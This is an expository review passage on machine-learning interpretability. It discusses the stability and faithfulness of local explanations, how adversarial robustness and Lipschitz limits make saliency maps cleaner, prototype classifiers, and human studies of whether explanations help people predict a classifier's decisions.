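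Accurate local explanations sometimes have to differ between inputs. The earlier rule approves everyone who earns at least $30,000. Earning another $1,000 would get an applicant who earns $29,500 approved but wouldn't change the result for one who earns $60,000, so giving both the same local explanation would mislead at least one of them. The rule is still very easy to understand, so unstable local explanations don't show that a model is hard to understand.

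Forcing explanations to agree can also hide differences in how a model treats people. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show explanations for two people in a criminal-justice dataset who differ only in whether the data record them as African American. Their penalty made the two explanations more consistent. In a self-explaining network, the penalty also changes the model, because the coefficients produce the prediction. But if a model counted previous convictions more heavily for Black defendants, and a separate program smoothed only its explanations until they matched, an auditor who relied on them would miss the discrimination.

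Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, let users choose how much weight to give to each property. They note that no explanation can be as faithful, stable, smooth and simple as possible all at once unless the function is linear. A small example shows the conflict between the first two. Suppose a model has a slope of 1 at one input and 3 at a similar one. We choose slopes e₁ and e₂ for the explanations by minimising

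(e₁ − 1)² + (e₂ − 3)² + w(e₁ − e₂)²

where w is the weight on stability. With w = 0, both explanations are exact. With w = 1, they give slopes of about 1.67 and 2.33, and as w grows, both approach 2. Reducing the model's curvature avoids this compromise, because the true slopes are then closer together.

Instability can be a warning sign. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that if an explanation varies much more than the model does, it must be inaccurate somewhere nearby. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further, arguing that robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones, and that different methods should then agree on some themes. Agreement between methods is better evidence than the stability of one method, because a constant, false explanation would be stable but is unlikely to match the others. However, methods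 that blur the model in similar ways could still make the same mistakes.

Khan and colleagues' comparison of LIME and SHAP suggests that stability is an unreliable guide to faithfulness. On neural networks trained on four datasets, LIME was more stable on all four. Their faithfulness score measures how much the prediction changes when one alters the features an explanation ranks as important. SHAP scored better on two datasets and LIME on one, and they tied on the fourth.

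Some evidence suggests that stability helps people with particular tasks. According to Tadesse and colleagues, Nofshin and others found in 2024 that people did better with robust explanations when reasoning about "what if" questions, and with faithful ones when checking a model against rules. This makes sense, because someone who uses the explanation of one case to predict another needs it to hold for both, while an auditor needs to see the exceptions. But the study compared kinds of explanation, and developers can make explanations more robust without making the model any smoother. The finding therefore supports regular models only if regularity is what makes the explanations robust.

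## Image classifiers with cleaner gradients

For an image classifier, the usual counterpart of a local linear explanation is a *saliency map*, an image that shows how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's score. It is often computed directly from the input gradient. The maps of ordinary neural networks tend to look noisy, but they become much cleaner if training makes the network less sensitive to small changes in the input. Researchers often call such networks more interpretable. They may mean that the maps look meaningful, highlight the regions people use to recognise an object, or help people predict what the network will do. These claims need separate evidence, because a map can look like a dog without showing how the network distinguishes dogs from wolves.

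### Where the noise comes from

Imagine images of four pixels, each with a value from −1 (black) to 1 (white), in which the two bottom pixels always match. Two classifiers make their decision by checking whether a score is positive:

A = top left + top right

B = top left + top right + 5 × bottom left − 5 × bottom right

The last two terms of B cancel on every image of this kind, so both classifiers give the same scores and fit the training data equally well. But A's saliency map highlights only the top pixels, while B's is five times as bright at the bottom.

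B's map is accurate, because B really is that sensitive to the bottom pixels. An image with two white pixels at the top and two grey ones (value 0) at the bottom scores 2 on both classifiers. Darkening one bottom pixel by 0.19, brightening the other by 0.19 and darkening the top pixels by 0.04 lowers B's score to about zero. Researchers use the term *adversarial example* for an image altered slightly in a way that changes a classifier's decision.

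A penalty on gradient size favours A, whose squared gradient components add up to 2, compared with 52 for B. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar too, so large opposite weights on them have little effect on the model's output for ordinary images. This is probably one source of the static.

A small Lipschitz constant isn't enough to remove it. Dividing B's score by √52 ≈ 7.2 gives L = 1, but the saliency map looks the same because it shows only relative brightness. The limit helps if training also rewards large scores, because with L = 1, A can give the example image a score of 1.41 while B can give it at most 0.28.

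Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, derived the general rule for linear classifiers like these. If w is the list of weights, the distance from an image x to the nearest point where the decision changes is

|x · w| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ × |cos δ|

where δ is the angle between the image and the saliency map, treating both as lists of numbers. So for a given image, a more robust linear classifier always has a map that looks more like the image or its negative. A's map is proportional to the example image, which makes δ zero. For B, δ is about 79°.

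Etmann and colleagues call the left-hand side of this equation, with the gradient in place of w, the *alignment* between image and map. They proved a similar result for many networks without constant terms, but most networks have constant terms, so they also ran experiments. They trained 16 networks on handwritten digits and adjusted a standard photograph classifier, varying the strength of a penalty on the squared gradient of the training loss. The typical alignment rose with the typical robustness for photographs, while for digits it rose and then levelled off. The connection was stronger in more linear networks.

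They warn against equating alignment with interpretability. A helpful map of the handwritten 5 from earlier would highlight the six black pixels that make it look like a 6 when they turn white. But those pixels have value zero, so highlighting them adds nothing to x · w and increases ‖w‖, which lowers the alignment. Storing the same image differently, e.g. with black as −1, also changes the alignment.

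### Judging maps by eye

Tsipras and others trained networks on adversarial examples, a method called *adversarial training*, and observed that structures from the original image reappeared in the networks' saliency maps. They described this as an unexpected benefit of robustness. Etmann and colleagues wanted to explain the observation.

Other papers report similar impressions. In *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020), maps of small photographs appear less noisy and closer to the originals. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) describes networks trained to produce consistent maps for a digit and slightly altered copies of it. It reports that the maps of unaltered digits also improved greatly, with little effect on accuracy.

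A gradient map that looks like the original photograph is only weak evidence that the map explains anything about the classifier. A filter that traces outlines also produces a clean, recognisable picture, and that picture contains no information about any classifier.

Images in which researchers know which part matters provide better evidence. In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) used images that combine a digit with a meaningless block. Of the 2.5% of pixels highlighted most strongly, 43.8% fell in the block for an ordinary network, compared with under 1% for both an adversarially trained network and their own 1-Lipschitz network. At least for these simple images, the robust networks' cleaner maps are also better at leaving out what is irrelevant to the task.

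Some researchers have also asked whether the connection works in reverse, so that training a network to have interpretable gradients makes it robust. Noack and colleagues study this in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019). *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposes using an image's saliency map during training to imitate adversarial training. It reports better robustness on four image datasets, with larger gains from finer and stronger maps. If this holds up, the connection runs in both directions, but it links two properties of networks and doesn't depend on what people understand.

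Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) ran a pilot study with 11 people in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They trained small networks on handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers, with a penalty on the input gradient. The comparison networks included ordinary ones and "distilled" ones, which use an earlier defence against adversarial examples. They then altered images until each network gave a chosen wrong label. Each person saw 30 altered images without the original labels and named the two labels they thought a reasonable classifier would be most likely to give, or answered that no label was plausible.

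| Training | Digits: first answer matched the network | House numbers: first answer matched the network | Digits: mistake reasonable | House numbers: mistake reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 40.0% | 26.0% | 63.3% |
| Distilled | 0.0% | 1.7% | 23.5% | 25.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 46.3% | 41.8% | 81.5% |

The penalised networks did best in every column. But the percentages appear to be based on only 50 to 60 judgments per network and dataset, so 16.4% is probably 9 out of 55. The difference between ordinary and penalised networks in the share of unreasonable mistakes narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07 for digits and 0.08 for house numbers). Ross and Doshi-Velez also counted a mistake as reasonable if people found the image unrecognisable. Robust networks usually change their answers only after larger alterations, which could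 make more images unrecognisable.

The study is also relevant to predicting a model, because people were in effect guessing the network's output. They guessed correctly more often for the penalised networks, although they knew nothing about how any of the networks worked. This suggests that the penalised networks make mistakes more like a person's, so someone who expects the network to label an image as they would will be wrong less often. However, even for the penalised networks, fewer than half of people's first answers matched the network's output.

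Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the gradients by eye and said they couldn't make any quantitative claims about them. Participants in their pilot study didn't rate any saliency maps. The pilot also left out adversarially trained networks, which Ross and Doshi-Velez said a larger study should include.

### Matching the regions people use

Serrurier and colleagues combined a limit on the Lipschitz constant with a particular training loss. For two classes, with y = 1 for the first and y = −1 for the second, the loss is

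(average score of class 2) − (average score of class 1) + λ × average of max(0, m − y·f(x))

The first two terms push the average scores of the classes apart. The last term penalises any image whose score is on the wrong side of zero, or on the right side by less than a margin m.

This loss comes from *optimal transport*, which in its simplest form pairs the images of one class with those of the other to minimize the average distance within a pair. If x and z are a pair, the best 1-Lipschitz function satisfies f(x) − f(z) = ‖x − z‖. Its slope cannot exceed 1, so it must climb at the maximum rate along the whole straight line from z to x. The gradient at x therefore points along that line, and the saliency map shows which pixels differ between the image and its partner.

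Serrurier and colleagues prove this for the ideal solution, which a trained network only approximates. The result also depends on pixel distances, which often don't match people's sense of similarity. Following the gradient produced recognisable changes in photographs of faces, such as opening a closed mouth. They concede that the changes were less convincing on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

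To compare the networks' maps with people's, they used ClickMe, an existing collection of human judgments of which parts of about 200,000 ImageNet photographs are important. For each photograph, they calculated the correlation between the pixels' importance rankings in the network's map and in the human map. They divided the average correlation by the typical agreement between people, so a score of 1 means the network's map matches people's judgments as closely as those judgments match each other.

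| Network | Accuracy | Alignment with people |
|---|---|---|
| Swin (a recent, more accurate design) | 85.2% | 0.03 |
| ResNet50, ordinary training | 76.0% | 0.33 |
| ResNet50, adversarial training | 74.8% | 0.33 |
| ResNet50, trained to match human maps | 77.0% | 0.44 |
| 1-Lipschitz with transport loss | 67.0% | 0.54 |
| The same, with twice the parameters | 70.0% | 0.57 |

The 1-Lipschitz networks even scored higher than a network trained specifically to match people. Some of the difference may come from reduced noise. People tend to mark whole regions, so noise in a map lowers its correlation with their marks even if the brightest part is in the right place. The 1-Lipschitz networks were also 6 to 9 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet50.

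The adversarially trained network is the most informative comparison for the general claim about robustness, and it scored no higher than the ordinary one. Cleaner-looking maps therefore may not match people's maps any better. But this is only one network, and its adversarial training was probably mild, since its accuracy is very close to the ordinary network's.

These results can't show how much of the improvement comes from the Lipschitz limit and how much from the loss. The ordinary networks had neither and also used different internal components, and no network had the limit with an ordinary loss. Testing the transport loss without the limit wouldn't work, because a network that separated the classes could keep reducing the loss just by scaling up its scores.

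The mathematics suggests that both the Lipschitz limit and the loss matter, because the limit restricts the length of the gradient and the loss determines its direction. Some earlier work suggests that the limit can help without this loss. Etmann and colleagues cite an observation by Anil and others that Lipschitz networks have interpretable saliency maps, and Serrurier and colleagues cite a study by Fel and others in which explanations of 1-Lipschitz networks scored better. Neither result shows how much of the improvement in alignment with people comes from the limit.

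Serrurier and colleagues call their comparison "a large-scale human experiment", but the people in it marked photographs for an earlier project and never saw the networks' maps. A network can also rely on the same region as people but use different features within it. Maps from another of their networks suggested that it recognised cats mainly by eye colour and nose size. Someone who saw the face highlighted might wrongly assume that the network used the whole face.

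The maps do describe the network's own behaviour better. Serrurier and colleagues replaced groups of pixels with random values and checked whether the score fell more when the map rated those pixels as more important. On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.240 for the 1-Lipschitz network and 0.004 for the ordinary one. An ordinary gradient accurately describes the effect of tiny changes but is almost no use for predicting the effect of replacing a whole patch, which is closer to what a person would ask about. The higher correlation is still low, so a person who relied on the map would often be wrong.

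### Comparing images with prototypes

In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) train a classifier that has one example image per class, called a *prototype*, and assigns each new image to the class of the closest prototype. They argue that people can understand the classifier's decisions as long as they can understand the prototypes. The classifier compares images by their *embeddings*, short lists of numbers computed by a neural network φ, instead of by their raw pixels.

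Their main theorem concerns how robustness carries over from embeddings to images. Suppose the classifier gives the same answer for every embedding within a distance ε of φ(x), and φ stretches distances from x by at most a factor of L. Then the whole system gives the same answer for every image within

ε / L

of x, by the same reasoning as for any certified radius. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen themselves call the theorem "somewhat trivial", but it is useful because ε is easy to calculate. It is half the difference between the distances to the nearest wrong prototype and the right one. If those distances are 3 and 1, then ε = 1, and with L = 2 the certified radius is 0.5.

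They encourage a small L by adding random noise to each training image and penalising the network if the embedding moves too far. This doesn't guarantee that the embedding stays within the limit. In the final networks, 25% of the noisy digits and 95% of the noisy images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, still exceeded it. The robustness results therefore come from testing the networks against attacks rather than from proofs.

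When an attacker could change every pixel of a handwritten digit by up to 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1, the prototype classifier with the Lipschitz penalty still classified 52.9% of images correctly, while the accuracy of every network without the penalty fell to almost zero. The benefit was less consistent on CIFAR-10. Under an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, the prototype classifier was no more robust with the penalty than without it.

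Khan, Gehring and Paaßen argue that an interpretable model should change its prediction only when the image has changed enough to alter a person's judgment. They believe their digit classifier roughly meets this standard, but admit the argument is less clear for colour images. At the strengths they tested, people would generally still recognise the objects after the classifier had changed its answer.

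Even the claim about digits seems too generous. With a limit of 0.20, white strokes stay at 0.8 or brighter and the black background stays at 0.2 or darker, so almost anyone could still read the digit. Yet accuracy had fallen from about 98% to 53%. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen report no experiment with people, so they are relying on their own judgment of what people would recognise.

They label the prototype classifiers interpretable and the other classifiers uninterpretable, with or without the Lipschitz penalty, so their labels don't connect interpretability to the penalty either. A person who sees all ten prototypes still has to guess which one is closest to an image in the embedding. A Lipschitz limit ensures that almost identical images have similar embeddings, but images that look very different may also have similar embeddings.

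### Predicting what a classifier does

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could work out which features a classifier uses. They generated images of two kinds of abstract animal made of blocks, "Peekies" and "Stretchies", which differ in leg position. Among training images with ambiguous leg positions, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue. Block shape was also related to leg position.

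The researchers could change one feature at a time, so they could measure how much each one affected the trained classifier's decisions. Moving the legs altered the decision in 41.7% of cases, changing the colour in 7.1% and changing the shape in 3.9%. Changing the background altered it in 2.6%, but in no consistent direction, so they counted the background as irrelevant.

They recruited 240 people and analysed the answers of 192. Each person saw one kind of explanation and judged whether each of five features was relevant. One group saw a plain grid of images sorted by the classifier's score. Another saw *counterfactuals*, images that gradually changed until the classifier's answer changed. The last group saw images with regions highlighted to show "concepts" that a program had found inside the network.

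| Explanation | Correct on all features | Legs | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted images | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

People who saw the concepts did much worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and the overall difference between counterfactuals and sorted images wasn't statistically significant. So an elaborate explanation is sometimes no better than a list of examples, and can even mislead people.

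None of the groups saw saliency maps, but even a noise-free map would not have shown whether the classifier used colour or shape. An animal's colour and the shape of its blocks occupy the same pixels, so the map would highlight the animal's body in either case. Sixt and colleagues designed the images partly to create this difficulty. One participant who saw highlighted concepts complained that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation".

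Other researchers have asked people directly to predict a network's output. According to Sixt and colleagues, Alqaraawi and others did this with saliency maps in 2020, and participants' accuracy was low. Sixt and colleagues also cite evidence that people often rely on the model's predictions rather than on the explanations.

In a 2020 study by Borowski and others, natural images could help people understand a network's inner workings more than *feature visualisations*, artificial images that strongly activate part of a network. Serrurier and colleagues present feature visualisations from their 1-Lipschitz network, including a goldfish and a butterfly, that are much easier to recognise than an ordinary network's. These might help people more than the older visualisations did, but an image that is easy to name doesn't necessarily help anyone predict when the network will respond.

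In the experiment by Sixt and colleagues, the best support for cleaner gradients is that small, irrelevant changes in the counterfactual images misled some people. The images were meant to change only what mattered to the classifier, but the background colour also shifted slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, it moved by about 0.045 on average, compared with 0.662 for the legs. Twenty-one people mentioned the shift, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. A robust network's counterfactuals might contain fewer such changes. Sixt and colleagues used the same classifier for every group, so testing this would require a second classifier that relies on the same features but is less sensitive to small changes.
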